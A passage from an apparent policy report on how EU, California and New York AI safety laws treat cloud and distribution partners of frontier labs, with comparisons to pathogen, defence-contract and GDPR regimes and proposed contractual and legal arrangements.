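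Under California's law, a partner that fine-tunes a model becomes a frontier developer of the result if the fine-tuning itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is one-third of the compute used to train the original model, so a partner can exceed one threshold without exceeding the other. For example, if Microsoft used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to fine-tune a model originally trained with 10²⁷, it would exceed California's threshold but not the EU's, because it would have used only a fifth of the original compute.

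SB 53 may also discourage partners from promising more. A large developer can be penalized for not following its own framework. If Microsoft's framework clearly covered every OpenAI model on Azure, the attorney general might be able to enforce that promise. A framework that covers only first-party models carries less legal risk. Microsoft described the narrower scope of its 2026 framework as an alignment with regulation, which fits this explanation, though others are possible.

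### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced much of the Act's text with California's but kept several of New York's provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act places duties on frontier developers, and a company must have trained a frontier model to count as one. Amazon would therefore not take on those duties just by running Astra in a New York data centre. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, but this phrase only determines which models are covered. An earlier summary, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, concluded that the act doesn't regulate deployers as a separate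 class, and the final version doesn't seem to have changed this.

New York, like California, places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* also lists duties to file disclosures and report safety incidents. New York requires those reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and when Hochul signed the original act, she announced a limit of $3 million for later ones.

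Under the version of New York's law that legislators passed in June 2025, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model to another company, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the recipient became the developer and took on its duties. California's law has no such rule, so New York may have dropped the rule when it adopted California's text.

The answer is the same either way for the partnerships in this field, because the labs still own their models. A rule that applies only when the lab gives up full ownership would cover the outright sale of a model, but none of the licences and managed services that the labs have announced. The rule does show that legislators considered having duties move with a model, and chose full ownership as the trigger instead of control over release.

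The 2025 version also covered some models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. That could have included Apple if it distilled smaller models from Gemini. MultiState reports that the final act follows California's law on which models it covers, so the distillation provision was probably dropped too.

New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules and enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use these powers to ask labs how they supervise partners, but it would struggle to impose a developer's duties on a company that only resells a model.

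### The four roles compared

The table shows what each law requires of a partner because of its role with the lab's model. A partner that also trains its own large models has separate duties for those.

| Partner's role | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts the model | No model-level duty | No duty | No duty |
| Sells it unchanged | No model-level duty, unless the lab developed it for the partner to release under its own name | Probably no duty; a literal reading might require a report from a partner that is itself a frontier developer | Probably the same as California |
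| Builds it into its own product | Duties for the system; duties for the model only if the lab had clearly excluded the EU | Same as selling it unchanged | Probably the same as California |
| Fine-tunes it heavily | Becomes the modified model's provider, usually above a third of the original compute | Becomes a frontier developer if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations | Probably the same as California |

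### The case for putting duties on developers

It makes sense to regulate developers first because they know how they trained their models and can test them before anyone else has them. There are also few developers, so regulators can watch them closely, whereas thousands of businesses resell or build on their models.

The Commission also wanted the "vast majority" of businesses to be able to adapt existing models without an excessive burden. Hochul objected that New York's original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations" without enough detail. California's SB 1047 took a broader approach in 2024. It would have made operators of large computing clusters check customers who bought enough capacity to train a very large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 focuses on what developers disclose, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*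 links that approach to an expert report that stressed transparency.

Supporters of placing safety duties only on developers can argue that partners don't need their own. A lab remains responsible for its model wherever it is sold, so it has a reason to choose careful partners and write safeguards into its contracts. If OpenAI could be fined because Amazon monitored Astra badly, OpenAI would insist on better monitoring. Regulators would also have one company to hold responsible, whereas shared duties might let each company blame the other. And Amazon wouldn't have to repeat tests that OpenAI had already run on the same weights.

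Anthropic obtained monitoring from AWS for Claude Fable, apparently without any law requiring it, which is some evidence that a lab can get safety measures from a partner by demanding them. Anthropic's reasons may have had little to do with the AI Act, but a lab that feared a fine under the Act could make the same demand.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with €30 billion in turnover could owe €900 million. In California, a lab could owe at most $1 million per violation,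 which is trivial next to a cloud contract worth billions.

### When the partner controls the release

The argument assumes that the lab can refuse to supply a partner, or can make the partner change its plans. Suppose Microsoft's licence entitles it to a new OpenAI model, and it wants to launch the model in Copilot before OpenAI is satisfied with the safeguards. If OpenAI's framework requires OpenAI to wait, delivering the model could break SB 53, but refusing could breach the licence. A court probably wouldn't accept the contract as an excuse for breaking the law, but OpenAI might prefer a $1 million penalty to a dispute with a major shareholder. Microsoft would have no obligations under SB 53 unless the literal reading of the law's reporting duty is right.

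OpenAI has even less control if Microsoft already holds the weights, because it can no longer refuse to hand them over. The Commission could ask OpenAI to withdraw the model from the EU market, but OpenAI might not be able to remove it from Azure without Microsoft's help.

Microsoft launched Bing Chat with an early GPT-4 before OpenAI released the finished model. GPT-4 was probably too small for SB 53 to cover. If the companies did the same with a larger model today, OpenAI would have to publish a report by the time it supplied the model to Microsoft. That would be an improvement, since outsiders would at least know that the model existed. But a report on OpenAI's version might not describe the version Microsoft had tuned, which is what people used in Bing Chat.

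Developer-only duties can fail even when the developer and its partner agree. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. On Bedrock, AWS, not Anthropic, reads the flagged traffic. If AWS noticed that a customer had used Claude to cause a disaster, SB 53 wouldn't require AWS to tell the state, because the duty covers a developer's own models. The public documentation doesn't show that AWS would have to tell Anthropic either. Anthropic might first learn of the incident from the news, and its 15 days would start only then.

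Putting duties only on developers therefore works much better for testing a model's abilities than for filters, customer checks and monitoring, which the partner often controls. A model's underlying ability to help with a weapon is the same on every cloud, so there is little to gain from making Amazon test it again.

### Rules that do name hosts or distributors

None of the three laws makes a host or distributor responsible for severe risks from another company's model. Some other laws give them duties, but these mostly concern different harms.

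California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, comes closest to a safety rule for partners. It requires large providers of AI systems that generate images, video or audio to include hidden markers in their output that identify it as AI-generated. If a provider licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the markers working. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled them must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. AB 853, a 2025 amendment, adds that from 2027 websites can't knowingly offer AI systems or their weights for download if the systems lack the required markers.

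California already requires AI developers to pass a duty on to their licensees to deal with the fairly minor problem of unlabelled images. It has no similar requirement to prevent models from helping people make biological weapons, though image markers are easier to legislate for because anyone can check whether they work, while people could argue at length about whether a filter is good enough.

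In the EU, large cloud and data-centre companies have their own security duties under the NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law. They must manage risks to their systems and report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. If criminals stole Claude's weights from an AWS data centre in Europe, AWS would probably have to report it. But NIS2 deals with attacks on the host's systems, so it doesn't require AWS to stop a paying customer from misusing Claude, and it does little to prevent theft by the host's own leadership.

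A new EU product liability directive could matter more to partners. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product even when customers use it through the cloud. Injured people can claim compensation from the manufacturer and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, from the importer. They can also claim from a distributor that fails to identify a responsible company.

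Under the same directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive has no one-third rule, so if Microsoft tuned an OpenAI model with a small amount of training and accidentally removed its refusals, a court might hold Microsoft liable for a resulting injury, even though the Commission wouldn't treat Microsoft as the model's provider. The victim would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, sometimes with the help of legal presumptions. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property and lost data, and victims are compensated only after the harm has happened. But the prospect of liability might give a partner a reason to test its own version before release, which the AI Act mostly leaves to the lab.

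## How other industries pass safety duties to a recipient

AI law leaves most safety duties with the company that trained the model. In some older fields, lawmakers also put duties on whoever receives something dangerous or sensitive. US regulators must approve the recipient of a dangerous pathogen before anyone sends it. US defence contractors must pass security duties down to their subcontractors, and EU data protection law dictates much of what goes into a contract with a cloud company. Investigators have documented failures in all three systems.

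### Dangerous pathogens

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", germs and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin that could severely threaten public health. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005, amended several times since) generally bars laboratories from possessing, using or transferring a listed agent without a certificate of registration. Each certificate covers specific agents and activities at one site and lasts at most three years. The Attorney General runs a security check on the official responsible for compliance, everyone with access to the agents and, for a private company, anyone who owns half of it or more.

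Even if the recipient is registered, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the agriculture department's inspection service must approve each transfer in advance, and the recipient's certificate must already cover that agent. The approval lapses after 30 days, or immediately if the facts behind it change. Regulators can inspect a laboratory without notice. If they suspend its registration, it must stop using the agents at once and secure them.

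The rules are also stricter about modification than the AI laws in the EU and California, which mostly go by how much computing power a change to a model took. Regulators can exempt a weakened strain, but if anyone restores its virulence, the full rules apply to the result, however little work that took.

### The live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015 a private company found live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that killed anthrax spores with radiation and supplied them to laboratories working on defences against biological weapons. *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counts 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015.

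The approval system didn't catch these shipments because it exempts dead anthrax, and everyone believed the spores were dead. Nobody needed to approve the transfers, and the recipients didn't have to register. Dugway had tested all 86 of its batches and issued a "death certificate" for each, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). When Dugway used a new CDC method to retest the 33 batches it still had, it found live spores in 17.

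Part of the problem was that testing uses up the material, so a laboratory can test only a sample of any batch it plans to send. Suppose ten live spores remain, scattered at random, and the laboratory tests a tenth of the batch. The chance of missing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If only one live spore remains, the chance of missing it is 90%. The Army investigators also couldn't rule out that some damaged spores had repaired themselves after the test.

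Inspections didn't help much. Inspectors came every two or three years, and laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and tended to cut back their work with the agents. The inspectors checked written procedures and the building's condition but not the production methods. The investigators also found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced documents used to certify that the spores were dead. The investigators couldn't establish a single cause and concluded that the shipments had not put the public at risk.

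CDC suspended Dugway's registration in August 2015, after investigators found contamination outside primary containment in one of its laboratories. A one-star general and 11 other people faced possible punishment (Burns, 2016, *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*). The Pentagon stopped shipments of inactivated anthrax for about two years.

Regulators amended the rules in January 2017. A laboratory that inactivates a select agent must now have test data showing that its method works, and must send a signed certificate with every transfer of the inactivated material. The sender still judges whether the agent has been inactivated, but that judgement is now easier to check. By March 2018 the Pentagon reported carrying out 18 of the 35 recommendations that GAO tracked, but it had no way to measure whether they were working.

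An AI lab that wrongly places a model below a danger threshold would make the same kind of mistake as Dugway. Vetting the partner wouldn't help, because the safeguards that depend on the rating would never take effect. The Dugway case also suggests that a partner could gain something by repeating a lab's tests, since a recipient found in one sample what Dugway had missed for a decade.

### Security duties in defence contracts

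The Pentagon uses contract terms to protect sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, on its suppliers' computers. A standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that hold this information to follow a federal security standard with 110 requirements. The clause also binds subcontractors that handle the information, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Such a contract term, called a flow-down clause, makes a recipient accept the supplier's duties and pass them on. A contractor that stores the information with an outside cloud company must also make sure that the cloud meets a government security baseline.

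For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they complied with its security requirements. Auditors for the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen were unsuitable for the audit, for example because their contracts had expired. The auditors found deficiencies across the other nine, including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and unfixed known vulnerabilities.

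Nine contractors from a nonstatistical sample aren't enough to establish how common such failures were. The findings about the Pentagon itself are more damaging: its contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors met the standard and didn't always know which contractors held the information. The Pentagon therefore couldn't tell whether anyone was carrying out the duty it had formally passed down. In one case, classified material stayed on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years.

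In September 2020 the Pentagon told its contracting officers to verify that contractors had implemented the standard. This applied only to contracts it awarded or extended after 30 November 2020, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*. The inspector general was still finding problems three years later and described them in *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). That report drew on five audits and on support for five investigations, according to National Law Review's *DoD IG Report Provides Insight into Common Missteps When Protecting CUI* (2024).

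### Outside certification, and its suspension

The Pentagon's larger response was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program under which outside assessors would check many contractors. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) gives the original timetable. Phase 1 started on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Outside certification was due in the second year.

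On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase, four months before it was due to begin. According to the DoD CIO's *About CMMC*, contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, but they assess themselves every three years and confirm their compliance annually. The government also carries out some assessments.

The Pentagon blamed high costs, especially for small businesses, and what its chief information officer called "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", MeriTalk reported. The shortage was real. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, put the number of assessors at around 100 and cited experts who wanted thousands. More than half of the companies and others that responded to a Pentagon request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*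 (2026), though contractors have an interest in avoiding the expense. Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

A contractor that exaggerates its score still risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue companies that deceive it to get paid. Byte Back expects self-assessment scores to become evidence in such cases. That may deter deliberate lies, but it does less to stop companies from overrating their security by mistake.

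There is fairly good evidence that self-declared compliance was unreliable, but much less on whether outside certification would have fixed it, because the general requirement for it never took effect. Anthropic's public statement that its cloud partners must have equivalent security controls resembles the defence clause before the audits. It shows that Anthropic imposed a duty, but not who checks compliance. A shortage of assessors should matter less for AI, since the labs have only a handful of large partners.

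### Cloud contracts under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a hospital stores patient records on Azure, the hospital is the controller and Microsoft is its processor.

Article 28 of the GDPR lets a controller use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and requires a written contract. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, protect the data, and delete or return it when the service ends. It must also allow audits, including inspections, by the controller or an auditor the controller chooses.

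A processor needs the controller's written authorisation to bring in a sub-processor. It must impose the same data protection duties on the sub-processor and remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails. If the authorisation is general, the processor only has to tell the controller about changes and give it a chance to object. A processor that decides for itself what to do with the data counts as a controller for that use and takes on a controller's duties. Microsoft would be in roughly that position if similar rules covered AI models and it built an OpenAI model into Copilot for its own purposes.

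EU institutions follow a regulation whose rules on processors are very similar to the GDPR's. In 2020 their regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor, found that the institutions' agreement with Microsoft let the company change terms on its own, gave the institutions too little control over sub-processors and lacked meaningful audit rights. In March 2024 it ruled that the European Commission had broken the law in its use of Microsoft 365, partly because the contract didn't specify clearly enough what personal data Microsoft would collect and why.

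The supervisor ordered the Commission to suspend certain data flows to Microsoft outside Europe by 9 December 2024. The Commission then tightened the contract and its other safeguards, and the supervisor closed the case in July 2025. Because the order was addressed to the Commission as the customer, the Commission had to get Microsoft to agree to changes. A small hospital would find that much harder than a large institution with a legal deadline.

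Regulators can also punish the processor directly. In April 2022 the French data protection authority fined Dedalus Biologie, which supplied software to medical laboratories, €1.5 million after a leak of medical data on nearly 500,000 people. While moving customers to new software, Dedalus had extracted more data than they asked for, and its contracts lacked terms that Article 28 requires.

### How customers use their audit rights

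Few customers of the largest cloud companies seem to inspect data centres with their own auditors, although Article 28 suggests this arrangement. The standard terms of AWS and Microsoft steer customers towards reports by auditors the cloud company has hired. Microsoft's terms allow a further audit if the reports can't reasonably meet the customer's needs, but the two sides must first agree on its scope, timing and fees.

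Cloud companies have good reasons to offer customers an auditor's report instead of an inspection. Letting every customer inspect AWS's buildings would create a new security problem, and a specialist's report may be better than a visit by a small company's lawyer. But the cloud company chooses the auditor and influences what the auditor examines. When 22 European data protection authorities looked at public bodies' use of cloud services in 2022, they found that many had struggled to negotiate terms with the big providers. There doesn't seem to be a public count of customers that have carried out their own inspections.

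Customers do better when they are large or act together. After a 2018 study for the Dutch justice ministry found privacy problems in Microsoft Office, the ministry negotiated stronger terms, and Microsoft later extended similar terms to its other commercial customers. European banks and insurers have pooled their audits through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which audited Google Cloud in 2020. These firms had more reason than most customers to use their audit rights, because financial regulators required them to have such rights over important suppliers.

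### The three systems compared

| | Dangerous pathogens (US) | Defence information (US) | Personal data (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve the transfer | CDC or the agriculture department, before each transfer | Usually no separate approval; the recipient must accept the clause and have the required security status | The controller chooses the processor and must authorise sub-processors, often in general terms |
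| Who checks the recipient | The government, through security checks and inspections | Mostly the recipient itself, with some government assessments; outside certification is suspended | The controller, often through reports from the processor's auditors; regulators can investigate |
| Who is liable | Sender and recipient, each for its own duties | The contractor to the government; the subcontractor mainly to the contractor above it | Controller and processor, each for its own duties; the processor also answers to the controller for its sub-processors |
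| What happens on breach | Suspension or loss of registration, and civil penalties | Possible loss of contracts, and a lawsuit if the company misled the government | Orders to stop processing or transfers, fines, and compensation for victims |

The pathogen rules are the strictest about approval, the defence rules extend furthest down the supply chain, and the GDPR is the most detailed about the contract.

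### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The recipients in these systems seldom own shares in the supplier, provide its computing and compete with it at the same time. Microsoft does all three with OpenAI. Amazon and Google have each invested in Anthropic, rent it computing and sell their own models. A laboratory that received anthrax from Dugway had no comparable influence over the Army, and a defence subcontractor usually depends on the company that hired it for work. Some of these conflicts exist elsewhere. Defence companies often compete for one contract and cooperate on the next, and online shops that compete with Amazon run on AWS.

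A lab that found a serious breach might therefore hesitate to act on it. The closest precedent is the GDPR customer that depends on its cloud provider, and that is also the case in which the recipient has the most influence over its own inspection. In the pathogen system, the government makes the decision, so a sender can't waive the rules to protect a business relationship.

A processor also has no general right to use a hospital's records for its own purposes, while Microsoft's licence lets it use OpenAI's models in its own products. A rule limiting the recipient to the supplier's instructions would fit Bedrock fairly well but would take away much of what Microsoft bargained for.

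Regulators in these fields also have fairly definite criteria to check against. A germ is either on the list or not, and the defence standard has 110 requirements. Governments have no comparable standard for judging whether a model's filters or misuse monitoring are good enough, so an inspector at AWS would have to rely on the lab's criteria or invent some.

A recipient can pass on much of a model's usefulness without passing on the model. A registered laboratory that wants to share anthrax has to send some to another registered laboratory, and that transfer needs its own approval. Amazon can sell a model's answers to thousands of businesses while the weights stay in its data centre, so a regulator that approved the original delivery would know very little about who ends up using the model. Suspending a cloud provider would also be far more disruptive than suspending a laboratory. When CDC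 suspended Dugway, it stopped one laboratory's work with select agents, but a regulator that stopped AWS from running Claude would interrupt service for every Bedrock customer that relies on the model.

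## Arrangements that would extend safety duties to partners

Suspending a large cloud company would be very disruptive, so safety duties for partners need either to take effect before a lab delivers a dangerous model or to carry penalties smaller than suspension. Six arrangements could do this, and companies have already tried parts of most of them. Proposals without a named source, both model clauses, and the ratings in the table are the author's own.

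### A condition in the lab's framework

A lab could promise not to deliver a dangerous model until the partner shows that its safeguards are as effective as the lab's. Anthropic's policy contained something close to this until the 2026 rewrite. A stronger version might read:

> **Delivery to partners.** We will not give a partner a model that has reached a capability threshold, or its weights, until our safety officer confirms in writing that the partner's safeguards are at least as effective as those we require of ourselves. The officer will check again every six months, and after any major change to the model or the safeguards. We will publish each decision with a summary of the reasons. We will not sign or renew a contract that requires us to deliver a model before this check.

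The partner could use its own safeguards instead of copying the lab's. AWS, for example, could use its own filter if that filter caught as many dangerous requests as Anthropic's. A framework can't cancel a licence that the lab has already granted, but it can stop the lab from granting another on the same terms, so the clause ends with a limit on future contracts.

Only the lab has to agree to this change. At Anthropic, the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The lab would have to pay staff to test another company's filters, and its models might reach Azure or Bedrock some weeks later than they do now.

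The promise is weak because the lab that wrote it can also delete it, and because the officer who judges the partner works for a company that wants the sale. Publication would at least make a deletion or a lenient decision visible, and in California, a large developer can face a penalty for ignoring its framework while the promise is still in it. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the officer had checked AWS, but not that AWS deserved to pass, because the review doesn't cover outcomes.

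### Contract terms with audits and suspension

A contract can bind the partner directly. A flow-down clause for AI models, like the one in US defence contracts, could be fairly short:

A contract could require the partner to maintain the safeguards listed in the contract for the model and every modified version, and to require the same of anyone to whom it passes the model. The partner would let an independent auditor, accepted by both parties, inspect those safeguards once a year and after any serious incident. It would tell the lab about a serious incident within 24 hours of discovering it, and about any customer it suspends for dangerous misuse within 72 hours, but would not have to disclose the customer's prompts. If a failure of the safeguards created a risk of severe harm, the lab or the auditor could require the partner to suspend the model. The partner could go to arbitration, but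 the suspension would stand until the arbitrator decided. These terms would override any licence, exclusivity or delivery term.

Schedule A would describe the filters, monitoring, customer checks and protection of the weights, and list the uses the lab forbids. If Microsoft had accepted such a schedule in 2023, including OpenAI's ban on military use, it would have needed OpenAI's consent to sell GPT-4 to the Pentagon. Under the notice term, the lab would also learn of incidents sooner, which would start its 15-day deadline for reporting them to California.

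Both companies have to agree, and the partner gives up more because it pays for part of the audit and can no longer promise its customers uninterrupted service. A hospital that relies on Claude through Bedrock would reasonably object to suddenly losing access. The companies could limit the disruption by suspending only the affected feature, or by moving customers to an older model while the partner repairs the safeguards.

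Defence contractors accepted similar terms for years while hardly anyone checked their networks. A lab might also fail to check its partner, or might notice a breach and say nothing because it rents computing from that partner. The draft therefore lets the auditor order a suspension without the lab's approval. This would work even better if the auditor also sent a regulator a summary of each inspection.

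### A joint board with a veto

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board is a precedent, though Microsoft does not mention a veto in its public account of the board. A stronger board might have two members from each company and an independent chair, and require at least one vote from each company to approve a release. The companies would publish the members' names and the thresholds that trigger a review. The chair would have to report any breach to both companies' directors within, say, two days.

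The reporting duty is included because Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the India test. The chair should hold this duty, because a chief executive who had allowed the breach might not report it. The board should also accept confidential reports from both companies' staff. Anthropic gives its directors quarterly updates and lets its own staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, but the policy doesn't provide a similar channel for engineers at AWS.

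Each partnership would need its own board, because a Microsoft executive should not review Amazon's filters. The companies would also have to show each other unreleased products.

Microsoft could reasonably fear that OpenAI would use a veto to protect ChatGPT from competition by Copilot. The companies could reduce that risk by limiting the veto to the severe dangers in the published thresholds, requiring written reasons, and letting the chair settle a dispute within two weeks. These measures wouldn't help if both chief executives wanted to skip the review. The directors would then have to act, which they could do only if the report reached them in time.

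### A partner's framework for everything it serves

A partner could apply its own framework to every model it offers to customers, whoever trained it, without needing a lab or legislature to agree. Microsoft's 2025 framework came fairly close to such broad coverage.

The cost depends on how much testing the promise requires. Azure and Bedrock offer many models, most of them far below any danger threshold, so the partner could limit full reviews to models that a lab has rated as dangerous or that exceed a compute threshold. It could also accept the lab's recent test results for an unchanged model and test only its own filters and monitoring. Microsoft set a small precedent for this in its documentation. It said in 2023 that its guidance for Azure customers on OpenAI's models built on OpenAI's system cards, or safety reports.

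Partners have little reason to take on safety duties voluntarily, however, particularly when a broader promise brings more legal risk in California. In late September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies that joined the effort, so Google was apparently the only one of the three big cloud partners to sign.

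Microsoft and Amazon may have had good reasons, and the accord wasn't about other companies' models, but it doesn't suggest that they are eager to make public promises. A lab could make this promise a condition of the contract, or a law could require it of every large partner so that the more careful ones don't carry extra legal risk alone.

### Technical control by the lab

A lab can avoid relying on a partner's promises by running the model itself, as Anthropic does for Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Alternatively, the partner could run a sealed package of the model and the lab's filters, protected by confidential computing so that the model would stop working if the partner removed a filter.

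The partner has to accept a smaller role, and the lab needs engineers who can support its software on several companies' chips. Sharing the lab's filter also creates a safety risk, because any flaw in it affects every cloud at once. The partner should therefore be free to add its own filter, as Microsoft did for Llama 2, but not to remove the lab's.

Many businesses chose Bedrock because it keeps the lab away from their data, and they would see this arrangement as a step backwards. But Anthropic could control the filter without seeing the data that passes through it. It could approve the version that runs on Bedrock, while AWS staff review flagged prompts and send Anthropic only a count of the alerts. Anthropic would lose some ability to investigate, but it would know that the filter was running.

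### A law on whoever controls the release

Under the sixth arrangement, legal duties would fall on any company that can decide, in practice and under its contracts, to release a model, change its safeguards or withdraw it. OpenAI controls ChatGPT by this test, Microsoft controls Copilot, and AWS has at least partial control of the models on Bedrock. A small reseller that can't change anything would have no duties.

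For a model above a danger threshold, the controlling company would have to show that someone had tested the version it was releasing. It would also have to maintain the safeguards, report serious incidents to the regulator and admit outside auditors. These duties would apply without the partner's consent, which is their main advantage over a contract.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known research on cloud companies' role. It proposes that they act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state, much as banks check customers for money laundering and airlines check passengers. Cloud companies would secure models against theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, verify what customers report, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. For example, a cloud company could refuse to run a model that lacked a required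 licence.

This is useful for hosting, but it mostly has the cloud company checking the lab, and the concern with Bing in India was the reverse. Heim and colleagues also exclude services that offer ready-made models, such as Bedrock, from their definition, though they note that the same powers could help governments regulate those services.

They do address the problem that a cloud company may be a poor watchdog over a lab it partly owns. They see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the two have close ties, because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for cloud companies. In the longer term, they would consider rules to keep cloud companies and labs sufficiently independent of each other. These ideas resemble the sixth arrangement more than the intermediary role does.

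In 2023 Microsoft also backed a similar idea, at least in principle, when it supported a globally coordinated licensing regime for developing and deploying highly capable models. If each company needed its own deployment licence, Microsoft would need one for Copilot, but it didn't say whether it intended this.

A law's effectiveness depends on the agency that enforces it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a framework that would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release. Under that framework, the center couldn't block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Extending safety duties to partners would give such an agency more work.

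But covering partners wouldn't give assessors much more work. The same critique counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Adding three large cloud companies would bring the total to about eight, or fewer, since Google is on both lists. Assessors could also skip the model's abilities at a partner and check only the partner's filters, monitoring and security.

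### How far the 2026 proposals reach

Most proposals made in the United States this year would place duties on developers. The clearest exception is a policy paper on cybersecurity in which OpenAI asked governments to place security duties on companies that host and serve models as well.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of recommendations to governments published in June, would partly extend safety duties to cloud and distribution partners. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would very likely qualify, but only as developers of their own models.

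One recommendation does apply to partners directly. Any third party with privileged or pre-release access that it could misuse would need security appropriate to that access. If OpenAI gave Microsoft an unreleased model, Microsoft might have a legal duty to protect it from theft, but the recommendation would not require Microsoft to delay a launch or maintain the filters.

The framework would also require a developer to publish a safety report when it deploys a model for general access with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model had. If supplying Bedrock counts as the lab's deployment, and AWS's safeguards are materially weaker than the lab's own, the public would presumably learn about it. This may be the framework's most useful provision for partners, although Anthropic doesn't mention them in it. The framework keeps the 15-day incident rule, and the 15 days start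 when the developer discovers the problem.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine labs and their models, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model's release or use if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

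The power to block use could help with partners, since it might apply to a model that Azure was already selling. But an evaluator who examined only the lab would probably miss a broken filter at Microsoft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

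Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues proposed the bipartisan FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and duties would increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in qualifying spending and includes all the duties of the lower tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

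*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines deployment to include making a model available to a third party to use, modify or copy, so handing a model to Amazon would qualify. The bill also treats unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's law does so only if the access leads to death or injury. A lab that caught a host stealing its model would therefore have a reportable incident under the federal bill before anyone misused the copy.

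The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use when a catastrophe was imminent, according to PolicyRisk's summary. A provisional order would last about 45 days. Such an order would stop a partner only if it applied to the company holding the weights as well as to the lab. The bill would also stop states from creating new duties for developers in several areas, but states could still regulate deployers through consumer, privacy and criminal law, which might leave them some room to write rules for partners.

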